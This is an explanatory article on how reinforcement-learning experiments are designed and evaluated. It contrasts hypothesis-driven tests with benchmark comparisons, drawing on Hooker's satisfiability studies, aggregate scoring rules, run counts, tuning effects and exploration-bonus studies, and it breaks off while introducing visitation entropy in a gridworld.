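# Hypothesis-driven and benchmark-driven experiments in reinforcement learning

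## Two kinds of experiment and the terms they use

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers who propose a new learning method usually defend it with a benchmark comparison, in which they train it on a shared set of test problems, mostly video games and simulated robots, and show that it scores higher than earlier methods. This comparison does not show which part of the method produced the higher score, so it is little help in predicting how the method will do on a different problem. A hypothesis-driven experiment starts with a claim about how or why a method works and tests it under controlled conditions.

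### The vocabulary, in one maze

In a maze drawn on a grid, with a start square and a goal square, the *agent* is the program that moves through the maze, and the maze is its *environment*. At each time step the agent is in some *state* (here, the square it occupies), takes an *action* (up, down, left or right), moves to a new state and receives a *reward*. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze as its first example, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. One trip from start to goal is an *episode*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy.

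The usual measure of success is the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the first reward, R₂ the second, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps earns a return of about 0.85, and one that takes 200 steps earns less than 0.14. Without the discount, both would earn 1, so the return would not show which agent reached the goal faster.

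A *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. Under a policy that always takes the shortest route, the square next to the goal has value 1, the square before that has 0.99, and the next one back has about 0.98. Many algorithms learn estimates of these values and use them to choose actions. An experimenter can therefore measure the error in the estimates separately from the agent's score.

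The underlying mathematical object is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that the best policy depends on the discount factor, but that researchers normally report the undiscounted total reward on Atari games, which is not quite what most of their agents are trained to maximise.

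An agent also differs from the *algorithm* that produced it. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a single laboratory rat in a maze. The algorithm is the process that produces such agents, and it fixes both their starting condition (such as a neural network's initial weights) and the rules by which they learn. Most algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings such as the size of each learning update. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) defines the term broadly, as any input to the algorithm other than the environment. In the rat analogy, an algorithm with some hyperparameters still open is like a whole species. When a stated rule fixes all of them, leaving none for the user to set, the algorithm is *fully specified* and is like a single subspecies, the common lab rat. The rule can involve chance, as in Jordan and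 colleagues' experiments, where the algorithm drew its hyperparameters at random from a distribution defined in advance.

A *run* is one complete training of an agent from one *random seed*, the number that initialises the computer's random-number generator. A new seed changes the agent's initial weights and the chance events in the environment. These differences compound because the agent generates its own training data, so an early mistake changes what it sees afterwards. The score from a single run therefore describes only one agent, which may not be typical. When Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with the same algorithm in the same small maze, the best and the worst performed very differently.

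### Atari games and simulated robots

Two families of environment recur in the literature. The first is the Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), software built around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977. By default the agent receives the screen image, picks one of 18 joystick actions, and typically gets the change in the game's score as its reward. The environment appealed to researchers partly because other people had written the games for human players, so no researcher could have designed them to favour a particular method. The suite now has around 60 games. A single screen does not show the full state of a game, so researchers commonly give the agent its last four frames together, and Castro treats the games as only partially observable.

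The second family consists of simulated robots that must walk, balance or reach, using continuous forces instead of joystick positions. Most run on a physics engine called MuJoCo. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a software library of environments, lists eleven of these robot environments as frequent benchmarks. The *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) is a larger collection designed for measuring performance. It was still a standard benchmark in August 2026, when *V-Simba* (2026) described its tasks. The smallest has a state of three numbers and an action of one number, and the largest has a state of 223 numbers and an action of 38. The paper left out the tasks that it considered too easy.

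### Hooker's case against racing algorithms

The distinction between the two kinds of experiment came to reinforcement learning from operations research. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) complained that most experiments on search algorithms resembled track meets. An investigator coded an idea, tested it against known algorithms on standard problems, and published if it performed better. Hooker called this *competitive testing*, which corresponds to the benchmark comparison.

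Hooker made the familiar objection that races between algorithms are hard to make fair. Nobody can say how much tuning of a rival's code would match the tuning of one's own, and an established program may have been refined for decades. He also worried about the choice of problems. A problem typically enters the standard set through a paper whose algorithm solved it well, and new algorithms then get published by doing well on that set, so problems and algorithms are selected to suit each other even when nobody acts in bad faith. His most serious objection was that people learn little from the result. Each competitor includes every clever device its author can think of, so the entries differ in many respects at once and nobody can trace a win to any one of them.

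He called his alternative *scientific testing*, a name he admitted was deliberately honorific. This is the hypothesis-driven experiment, in which a researcher forms an idea of why an algorithm performs well, deduces a consequence, and runs a controlled experiment that could contradict it. He illustrated it with his own study of the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every formula in a list true. For the four formulas "x or y", "x or not-y", "not-x or y" and "not-x or not-y", no such assignment exists, because every assignment makes one of them false. A standard solver picks a variable, gives it a value, simplifies the remaining formulas and repeats. If it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and tries the other value. The search forms a tree, and the *branching rule*, which determines which variable to set next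 and which value to try first, can change the size of that tree by orders of magnitude.

Solvers entered in the public challenges of the time differed in their branching rules and in many other ways. Hooker and Vinay (1995), in *Branching Rules for Satisfiability*, wrote one deliberately simple solver and varied essentially only its branching rule. They tested nine rules on 152 problems in 11 classes.

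Hooker and Vinay started with a successful rule named after Jeroslow and Wang. The rule favors a literal (a variable or its negation) that appears in many short formulas; each formula of n literals that contains it adds 2⁻ⁿ to its score. The original rationale was that a formula of n literals rules out a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all possible assignments, so satisfying the highest-scoring formulas first should leave a remainder that is more likely to have a solution. Hooker and Vinay called this the Satisfaction Hypothesis and looked for predictions that could turn out false.

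The hypothesis makes two testable predictions. The first is that a rule that estimates the chance of a solution more accurately should search better. The Jeroslow-Wang score leaves out the fact that setting a literal to true also shortens the formulas containing its negation, which makes them harder to satisfy. A corrected rule that subtracts this effect gives a more accurate estimate, but it was slower than the original in nine of the 11 classes. This may be because the negation of the corrected rule's best literal is always its worst, so the solver must take the worst available branch whenever it backs up. The second prediction is that a *reversed* rule, which picks the literal whose negation scores highest, should choose badly, perhaps worse than chance. It did about as well as the original in eight classes and beat random choice in nine, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

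The rival explanation, the Simplification Hypothesis, was that good rules work by leaving simpler subproblems, with fewer and shorter formulas. Most branches of a large search contain no solution, so a rule can save time by keeping those branches short. Because the solver will usually have to explore both values of a variable, the hypothesis suggests a "two-sided" rule that adds the score of the variable to the score of its negation. The two-sided rule beat Jeroslow-Wang in 10 of the 11 classes, and the difference was statistically significant in five. On one class of 100-variable problems, the average time fell from 461 seconds to 183.

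Hooker and Vinay refuted the hypothesis they rejected more firmly than they confirmed the Simplification Hypothesis. Taken literally, the mathematical model behind the Simplification Hypothesis has the same defect as the corrected rule, which is that the best choice is the opposite of the worst. They had to drop a term from the model to get a usable rule, and they had tried the same change for the rejected hypothesis. Hooker claimed only that the model's predictions were consistent with experiment and that the work was a first step.

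The study's plain solver was generally slower than those in the public challenge because it left out the devices that made them fast, and Hooker conceded that the study made no contribution by conventional norms. But the study gave a reason to expect one untried rule to beat another, and that reason held up in testing.

### Measuring what the claim predicts

Hooker concluded from this work that experimenters should "measure what is predicted by the model, and nothing more". Both hypotheses were about the size of the search tree, so the right measure was the number of nodes, not running time. Hooker and Vinay reported running times for most comparisons, which does little harm when two rules take about the same time per node. But their most refined estimate of the chance of a solution needed 10 to 1,000 times as much computation at each node, so a rule using it would have been slower even if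 it chose branches well. They therefore compared node counts for this rule, in the five classes where the solver always finished. Jeroslow-Wang still needed about as few nodes or fewer in four of them, though the difference was significant in only one. This result is better described as a lack of support for the Satisfaction Hypothesis than as a refutation of it.

Hooker argued that studying tree size is useful even though users care about speed, because someone who understands tree size and separately knows how long each node takes can predict the speed. If tree size and time per node depend on each other, researchers need to model and test that dependence separately.

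Return plays the same role in reinforcement learning as running time does in Hooker's example. It is what people ultimately want, and everything in the method affects it. If someone claims that a component works by making value estimates more accurate, the experiment should measure that accuracy first, and then return.

Hooker wanted to keep benchmarks for development, where they are used to check a finished product. For research, he wanted problems built so that an experimenter can vary one characteristic at a time, and he recommended factorial designs.

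### How common each kind is

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, brought Hooker's terms into reinforcement learning and counted how often researchers do each kind of experiment. They searched the 2022 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for papers with reinforcement learning in the title or keywords. They found 188 and removed those whose main contribution was theoretical, which left 144. One paper could count under several headings.

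| Type of experiment | What counted | Papers | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compares the performance of two or more methods on one or more environments | 131 | 91% |
| Ablation | Examines how hyperparameters, network structure or components affect performance | 73 | 51% |
| Scientific testing | Aims to further understanding of how an algorithm works | 51 | 35% |
| Qualitative | Gives illustrations or examples | 49 | 34% |

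Most papers that tested an explanation also included a comparison. Of the 144 papers, 131 contained benchmarking and 51 contained scientific testing, so at least 38 must have contained both.

The 35% figure is uncertain because "scientific" is defined by an experiment's purpose, which a reader has to infer, and because the category overlaps with ablation. Elsewhere in the paper, Jordan and colleagues give a test of sensitivity to a hyperparameter as an example of scientific testing, while the survey lists the effects of hyperparameter choices under ablation. A stricter or looser reading could change the figure considerably, but seems unlikely to close the gap with 91%. Jordan and colleagues argue for shifting the balance partly because a reliable ranking can take hundreds of runs or more per method and environment, and partly because, as Hooker points out, a ranking does not explain why one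 method does better than another.

### Demonstrations

Some well-known results in the field fit neither of Hooker's categories. Patterson and colleagues call them *demonstrations*, meaning engineered systems that show something is possible. They cite TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, and the first experiments with DQN, the deep-learning agent that learned to play Atari games from the screen. A demonstration can be worth publishing without comparison to a rival method because it does something nobody had done before. A scientific study, as they use the term, poses a clear hypothesis that could turn out false and controls for other explanations of the result. They consider both useful but see harm in confusing them, for example by treating an impressive score as evidence about why the system works.

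Their account of how the use of environments changes over time helps explain why the mixing happens. Atari and the MuJoCo robots began as *challenge problems*, which no one knew how to solve, so a good score was a notable result on its own. As methods improved, the same environments became *benchmarks*, points of reference with well-understood scores. During the transition, reviewers still wanted a clear improvement over a growing list of mediocre methods, and authors overfitted to the environments to provide one. Patterson and colleagues prefer to use a mature benchmark as a sanity check, because a notably poor score suggests that something in the new algorithm is broken.

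Both kinds of experiment can use the same environments. Hooker and Vinay's hypothesis-driven experiment used 152 problems from a benchmark library. Castro argues that Atari games can also be used this way, though many researchers now consider them saturated because further gains are so hard to get. He would keep the games but ask which ones a method improved on, whether those games have something in common, and whether the improvement survives a change of hyperparameters.

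## What a benchmark comparison can and cannot establish

A benchmark comparison usually gives each method one number, and the method with the highest number wins. Researchers make several choices in reducing thousands of game scores to that number, and some can change the winner.

### How an aggregate score is built

Researchers first make several runs of each algorithm on each environment. The raw scores are on very different scales. A strong agent scores about 20 in the Atari game Pong and about 50,000 in Road Runner. Researchers therefore *normalise* each score, which means expressing it relative to a reference score on the same environment. They then give each environment a weight and take the average. In their 2024 position paper, Jordan and colleagues write the aggregate score of algorithm i as

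yᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ qⱼₖ · E[gⱼ(Xᵢⱼ, k)]

Here Xᵢⱼ is the performance of algorithm i in one run on environment j, and E stands for the average over all possible runs. The function gⱼ normalises that performance relative to a baseline k, and qⱼₖ is the weight on that combination of environment and baseline. The weights sum to 1. A common choice for gⱼ is the *performance ratio*:

gⱼ(x, k) = (x − aⱼ) / (E[Xₖⱼ] − aⱼ)

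where aⱼ is the lowest possible score on environment j. On Atari, the usual baseline is a human game tester who worked with the developers of DQN, and the score of a random player takes the place of aⱼ. An agent with a "human-normalised" score of 1 therefore does as well as that tester, and an agent with a score of 0 does no better than random play.

Which algorithm ranks first can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose algorithm A scores 100 and 20 on two games, algorithm B scores 60 and 50, and the lowest possible score is 0.

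| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw score | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| B, raw score | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| B relative to A | 0.60 | 2.50 | 1.55 |
| A relative to B | 1.67 | 0.40 | 1.03 |

If we divide each score by A's, A scores 1 by definition and B scores 1.55, so B wins. If we divide by B's instead, B scores 1 and A scores 1.03, so A wins. The winner changes because dividing by a smaller number magnifies a lead, and each algorithm leads on the game where the other is weaker. A human baseline has the same problem. B would win if the human tester scored 100 and 20 on the two games, but A would win if the tester scored 60 and 50.

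In their 2020 paper on evaluation, Jordan and colleagues traced this flaw to a 1986 article by Fleming and Wallace. The geometric mean, which for two games is the square root of the product, removes the flaw. B then scores 1.22 relative to A, and A scores 0.82 relative to B, so B ranks higher whichever algorithm is the baseline. But the geometric mean still treats equal gains in score as equally hard, which is wrong for a game whose score jumps whenever the player completes a level. Jordan and colleagues instead proposed *performance percentiles*, which replace the ratio with the probability that a run of the algorithm beats a run of the baseline.

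The choice between performance percentiles and performance ratios also changes how real algorithms rank. The eight algorithms in the 2024 paper included a version of Q-learning (a method that learns the value of each action) that sets its own step size. It ranked second under percentiles and last under ratios. A version of actor-critic, which learns a policy and a value function together, ranked fifth under percentiles and first under ratios.

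Equal weights can also mislead, for example when a suite contains many slight variants of one problem. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) instead set the weights by an imaginary game. One player picks an algorithm to get a high score, and an opponent picks the environment and baseline to keep the score low. In the example above, the opponent puts a weight of 0.6 on game 1 with A as the baseline and 0.4 on game 2 with B as the baseline. Both algorithms then score 0.76, which is reasonable because each is better at one game.

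### How many runs a ranking needs

The formula averages over all possible runs, but a real experiment has only a few. Jordan and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ran eight standard algorithms on each of 14 small environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart or crossing a grid, about 334,000 times per pair, or about 37 million runs in all. They treated these results as the truth, then simulated smaller experiments by sampling from them. They did this 1,000 times at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment, to see what a researcher with only that much data would have concluded.

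The 95% confidence intervals for each imitation experiment were computed by *bootstrapping*, which means redrawing the data many times with replacement, recomputing the score each time and taking the range of the results. With 100 runs, the intervals averaged about 0.150 wide under equal weights and 0.183 wide under the game-based ("adversarial") weights, which the experimenter has to estimate from the same noisy data. Aggregate scores in this setup generally lie between 0 and 1, so two algorithms could differ by a tenth of the scale and still have overlapping intervals.

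The bootstrap intervals were also unreliable with few runs, missing the true score more often than the 5% allowed for a 95% interval. For equal weights, Jordan and colleagues put the number of runs needed at more than 100 in their main text, but at least 50 in the caption to the graph of failure rates. With adversarial weights on both environments and baselines, about 10 runs were enough, but only because the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. None of these numbers is a safe general rule. In a similar check in their 2020 paper, with four algorithms and nine environments, bootstrap intervals failed in 11.2% of experiments at 10 runs, 8.4% at 100 and still 6.9% at 10,000.

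Algorithms with similar scores take the most runs to tell apart, because an interval narrows only with the square root of the number of runs. Ten times as many runs make it about three times narrower, so the equal-weights interval would still be about 0.05 wide at 1,000 runs. In the 2024 study, Jordan and colleagues compared three algorithms with similar scores and three with well-separated scores, and counted how many had intervals that overlapped the top-scoring algorithm's. They found that the similar ones took many more runs to tell apart, and concluded that finding the best algorithm under adversarial weights could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one algorithm dominates on every environment.

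That figure may be too high, because two intervals can overlap even when a direct test would detect a difference. It may also be too low, because bootstrap intervals are narrower than more reliable ones. When the 2020 study used a more conservative method based on the t-distribution, 1,000 runs were enough to separate only 34% of algorithm pairs. Separating 83% took 10,000 runs, and the remaining pair was nearly tied.

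Highly cited papers in deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, often report one, three or five runs because each run takes so much computing time. Training one agent on one Atari game for 40 million frames took one to two days on a graphics processor in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024). At that speed, 100 runs on each of 26 games would take 7 to 14 years of processor time per algorithm.

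### Games, tuning and training time

More runs make a ranking of algorithms more precise, but only for the games, hyperparameters and training length tested. Changing any of these can change the ranking.

Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later agent that adds six improvements to it, on several subsets of the Atari games. Which agent scored higher depended on the subset. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *offline* learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try things out. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, the largest recent study, they trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of processor time. No algorithm dominated, and subsets of the data as large as established benchmarks gave conflicting rankings.

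Omi and colleagues also showed the effect of tuning. They first ran earlier algorithms with the original authors' code and recommended settings, then tuned each one separately for each dataset. On the 49 datasets common to both sets of runs, the algorithm IQL overtook another, BCQ, after tuning. Simple imitation of the recorded actions, which had often ranked near the bottom of an earlier leaderboard, became much more competitive.

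Tuning can produce an apparent advance, as an episode from 2019 shows. Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, an Atari agent meant to learn from little data, and a new benchmark of 26 games that allowed only 100,000 actions per game, about two hours of play. SimPLe beat Rainbow, then the leading agent. Van Hasselt and colleagues then retuned Rainbow for the shorter training without changing its algorithm. For example, they updated the network after every step instead of every fourth. The retuned Rainbow beat SimPLe. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that the original settings could be called overtuned to the long benchmark, and the new ones to the short benchmark.

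Obando-Ceron and colleagues then tested how well settings transfer. They varied 12 hyperparameters in two agents on 26 games, with five runs per setting and about 108,000 runs in total. For each hyperparameter, they ranked the possible values by final performance and measured how much the ranks changed across conditions. The rankings were mostly consistent between the two agents, which is unsurprising since both are forms of Q-learning. They mostly did not hold between short and long training, and they varied most between games. For batch size (the number of stored experiences the agent learns from at each update), the order from best to worst could reverse completely from one game to another. Researchers often tune on three to five games and then report results on the whole suite. These findings suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which games they tune on.

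Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, studied how training length affects comparisons between agents. Researchers working on the 100,000-action benchmark had mostly compared their agents with Rainbow and its relatives, which lead after 200 million frames. Rainbow and its relatives learn the whole distribution of possible returns, while simpler agents learn only the average. Korkmaz tested the 2016 *dueling* agent, which estimates the value of a state separately from the relative merits of the actions. After 100,000 actions, its median human-normalised score was 0.23, while three agents that learn distributions scored between 0.05 and 0.09. Its mean score, however, was 0.29, slightly below the 0.31 of C51, one of those three.

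The omission had inflated at least one result. The DrQ agent adds altered copies of the screen images to the dueling agent's training data. The DrQ paper reported an 82% gain over the retuned Rainbow. Korkmaz found a gain of only 11% over the plain dueling agent, and a later reimplementation did worse than the plain agent.

Korkmaz also gives a theoretical reason to expect reversals. It concerns a simplified kind of learner that estimates values as a weighted sum of d features. According to a result by Zanette and colleagues (2020), the reward such a learner loses to mistakes over K episodes grows roughly as

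d√K + √d · I · K

where I measures how poorly the features can represent the true values. A small model has a low d and a high I, so it learns quickly but stays inaccurate. Ignoring constants, a model with d = 10 and I = 0.1 loses about 4,200 over 10,000 episodes, while one with d = 100 and I = 0.001 loses about 10,100. Over a million episodes the order reverses, with losses of about 326,000 and 110,000.

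This theory covers worst-case problems and linear models. It shows that rankings can reverse between training lengths, but a ranking at one length may still carry information about another. Tuning may explain some of the dueling agent's advantage in Korkmaz's experiment. On the short benchmark, all the baseline agents used DrQ's hyperparameters, which DrQ's developers had chosen for an agent built on the dueling design.

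### A score difference has many possible causes

If a laboratory could do unlimited runs, tuned every method equally well and tested on every game, it would know exactly how far Rainbow is ahead of DQN. It still would not know why, which is Hooker's main objection to such comparisons. Rainbow adds six components to DQN, including the dueling design, a memory that replays surprising experiences more often, and noise in the network's weights to encourage exploration. Each component can be on or off, which makes 64 possible agents, and the comparison covers two of them. One component might account for the whole gain, several might help only in combination, or one might do harm that the others outweigh.

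Published agents also differ in ways that their authors do not present as part of the idea. Castro cites an experiment in which DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced only its optimiser, the routine that turns errors into changes in the network's weights. A new agent with a newer optimiser could beat DQN for that reason alone. Repeating the comparison would not reveal this, because the two agents would have different optimisers in every run.

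### Exploration bonuses beyond one famous game

Research on exploration had this problem for years. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they are good. The simplest method, *ε-greedy*, usually picks the action that looks best, but picks a random action with a small probability ε. Other methods add an *exploration bonus*, so that the agent learns from r = r_ext + β · r_int, where r_ext is the game's own reward, r_int is a reward for novelty and β sets the weight of the novelty reward.

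The standard test for bonuses was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. Reported scores rose from 6,600 points in 2016 to about 14,000 two or three years later. But the agents behind these scores also differed in architecture and training time. An early bonus method trained on 100 million frames, and a later one, RND, on 1.97 billion.

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, removed these differences. They added each of four bonuses to the same Rainbow agent, kept the agent's hyperparameters fixed, and trained it for 200 million frames with five runs per game. Two of the bonuses were *pseudo-counts*, which use a statistical model (CTS or PixelCNN) to estimate the number of times, N, that the agent has seen a similar screen, and add a reward of 1/√N. RND trains one network to imitate another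 that has random weights, and uses the error as the bonus because it is larger on unfamiliar screens. ICM uses the error in predicting the effects of the agent's actions. The comparison also included NoisyNets, Rainbow's original exploration method, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of using a bonus.

The scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training, already show how much the picture depends on the game:

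| Game | ε-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,529 | 2,790 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 954 | 991 | 951 | 904 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,426 | 1,435 | 1,443 | 1,220 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 680 | 320 | 12,156 | 96 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 4,959 | 5,439 | 6,489 | 5,932 | 13,982 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 3,708 | 5,037 | 3,332 | 4,433 |

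On Montezuma's Revenge, every bonus eventually beat ε-greedy. By the end of training, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, so RND had no advantage over the older pseudo-counts once training was equal. Six other games have rewards as sparse, including Gravitar, Venture and Private Eye. On these, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no difference between the bonuses and ε-greedy, except that ε-greedy was clearly better on Gravitar. ICM's high score on Private Eye at 50 million frames is an outlier, and five runs are too few to rule out luck. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt about as much on others. Only NoisyNets improved on ε-greedy across the suite.

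Ali Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was customary, which may have made them explore too much in other games. The researchers therefore retuned two of the bonuses on five other games. Scores rose on those five, but the bonuses still had little value on most of the remaining games. The researchers also extended training to a billion frames, but on the hard games this helped only RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

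The study tested bonuses on only one strong agent, Rainbow, so it does not show that bonuses are useless. Rainbow may already provide some of their benefit. It replays surprising experiences often, so it can learn from a rare event without a bonus that sends it back to the same place. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They also tested the RND bonus by itself. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) noted in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, an earlier version of the study, that RND's developers had used other techniques that were critical to its score. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that better bonuses caused the rising scores, but weaker evidence about the complete methods. Jordan and colleagues used a small gridworld to study a separate question, how a bonus affects an agent's exploration.

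### The case for benchmarks

The claims about exploration bonuses would have been hard to challenge without testing on many games. Bonuses did help in Montezuma's Revenge, and studying that game more closely could not have shown how unusual it was. Shared games and scoring rules also allowed Korkmaz to add a ten-year-old agent to a comparison that had left it out. Benchmarks make it harder to protect a claim by choosing favourable conditions, as long as someone also tests the unfavourable ones.

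Benchmarks can also reveal which ideas work only on small problems. A method that counts visits to each square of a maze has no direct equivalent in a video game, where the agent may never see the same screen twice. Jordan and colleagues would therefore keep benchmarks as "sanity or scaling checks" after controlled experiments have established how a method works. Such a check supports a much weaker claim than a ranking, so it can be less demanding. They want researchers to report failures as well as successes, so others can see where the method applies.

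Someone picking an algorithm for a new problem may need a ranking and care little about why the algorithm works. In the 2020 paper, Jordan and colleagues asked which algorithms do well across many environments with little or no tuning. They ran 11 fully specified algorithms 10,000 times on each of 15 environments. Two that adjust their own step size scored 0.46 and 0.44, and none of the others scored above 0.16. Every algorithm could perform almost optimally with good settings. They differed mainly in how often they failed, which a conventional comparison of tuned algorithms would not have shown.

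These uses all require a high score to be evidence of the ability in question. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) identifies four reasons it might not be, and tests five widely used benchmarks for each. The most frequently reported benchmarks failed the most tests.

However, a benchmark can still be useful when scores on it are high. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark on which AI agents try to reproduce the results of scientific code. Accuracy no longer distinguished the agents, but an improved version of the benchmark could still measure their efficiency and reliability.

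Castro makes a similar argument for Atari. He concedes that the suite might no longer be useful if the aim were to play Atari games well. But researchers want methods that transfer to other problems, and for that they need to understand how agents respond to different conditions. The games vary in difficulty, in how often they give rewards and in how they work, and most reviewers know them well enough to notice an odd result. Researchers have also built variants that hide parts of the screen, describe it as a list of objects, or replace the joystick's fixed positions with continuous movement. The last lets an experimenter compare discrete and continuous control on the same game.

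Castro advises looking for patterns among the games a method improved on, but this helps only if researchers allow for chance. With 60 games and five runs each, some games will show a large difference even between identical algorithms, and it is easy to invent an explanation that links them. A pattern found this way is a hypothesis, and testing it requires new runs, preferably on games not used to find it.

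## From a claim to a test: exploration bonuses in a small gridworld

Researchers often explain why a method works by claiming that one of its components changes some quantity inside the learning process, and that this change raises the return. A benchmark comparison tests only whether the component raises the return, so the explanation can be wrong about the intermediate quantity even when the method does score higher.

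This happened with C51, one of the agents in Korkmaz's comparison. Jordan recounts in *Scientific Experiments in Reinforcement Learning* that C51's developers presented it as a better way to approximate value functions, but their paper's experiments measured only performance. Other researchers then proposed more agents of the same kind, also based on their scores. In later experiments, learning the whole distribution of returns, as C51 does, helped only agents with neural networks. It gives the network richer features but does not represent values any better. Under the original explanation, agents without neural networks should have benefited too.

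To avoid this mistake, a researcher can write the claim as a chain (component, internal quantity, return) and test each link. They can then list rival explanations for the same rise in return and find a measurement for which those explanations predict different results. Finally, before any runs, they can write down which result would count against the claim. The 2024 position paper by Jordan and colleagues contains three small exploration experiments that are useful practice, partly because some of their predictions were too easy to satisfy.

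### The maze and the learner

The environment is a grid of four rooms with doorways between them. The agent moves up, down, left or right, but with probability 1/3 it slips and takes one of the other three actions at random. One goal is ten steps from the start and gives a reward of 5. Another is 17 steps away and gives 10. An agent that finds the near goal first may settle for it and never discover the better one.

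Whether the far goal really is better depends on the discount factor γ. Without slips, the near goal is worth 5γ⁹ from the start square and the far goal 10γ¹⁶, so the far goal is better only if

10γ¹⁶ > 5γ⁹, which means γ⁷ > 1/2, or γ > 0.906.

With γ at 0.99, the far goal is worth 8.5 and the near goal 4.6. With γ at 0.9, they are worth 1.85 and 1.94, so always going to the near goal is the better choice. Slips make both trips longer, which raises the threshold above which the far goal is worth more. If slips doubled the length of both trips, the threshold would be about 0.952. Jordan and colleagues do not state the discount factor for these experiments, but they describe agents that keep going to the near goal as "trapped", which makes sense only if γ was above the threshold.

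The learner is Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that stores an estimate of the return for every combination of square and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took toward the sum of the reward it received and the discounted estimate for its next action. The *step size* is the fraction of the difference that it corrects. The parameter λ, here 0.9, controls how much the correction also changes the estimates for the squares and actions that came just before. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a random action 2% of the time. Because the maze is small enough for a table of estimates, there is no neural network whose errors could explain the results. Jordan and colleagues averaged 100 runs for each condition.

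### The count bonus

The exploration bonus in these experiments depends on a simple count. When the agent takes action a in square s, it receives

r + β/√n(s, a)

where r is the maze's own reward, n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that square, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 5, the bonus is 5 on the first try, 0.5 on the hundredth and 0.05 on the ten-thousandth. The first try of any action therefore pays as much as the near goal. If the agent has tried every action along a 17-step route 100 times, the route still pays about 8.5 in bonuses, nearly as much as the far goal at the end of it. After 10,000 tries, it pays 0.85.

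This form of bonus comes from Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, but they used it differently. Their agent estimates the rewards and transition probabilities of its environment, adds the bonus to that model, and plans its actions from the result. They also derived β from a confidence interval, so that the planned values would very probably be no lower than the true ones:

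β = 1/(1 − γ) · √(ln(2·|S|·|A|·m/δ) / 2)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is the maximum number of experiences the model uses for each state-action pair, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For 100 squares, four actions, γ = 0.95, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a β of about 58 when the largest reward is 1. The largest β in the maze experiments was 5, where the largest reward was 10. The formula covers the worst case, so a smaller β may work well in practice, but the guarantee does not apply to it.

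Strehl and Littman also assigned the highest possible value to actions the agent had never tried. An agent that only adds the bonus to its reward lacks this incentive to try new actions, because it receives the bonus only after acting. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, illustrate the problem with a single state and two actions, which give rewards of 0.1 and 1. Both estimates start at zero. If an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate tries the worse action first, that action's estimate rises above zero and the agent repeats it forever. A bonus makes this worse, since it raises the estimate of the action already tried and leaves the other at zero.

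Their remedy is to add a second count-based term, C/(N + 1)ᴹ, to the estimates, both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates, where N is the count and C and M are settings. An untried action then looks attractive from the start. Without this term, a Sarsa(λ) agent in the maze whose estimates start at zero depends on its occasional random actions to try something for the first time, and the bonus can only affect how readily it does the same thing again.

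### Visitation entropy

The claim about bonuses is that they make an agent spread its visits more evenly. *Visitation entropy* expresses this as a number. If d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, then

H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) ln d(s)

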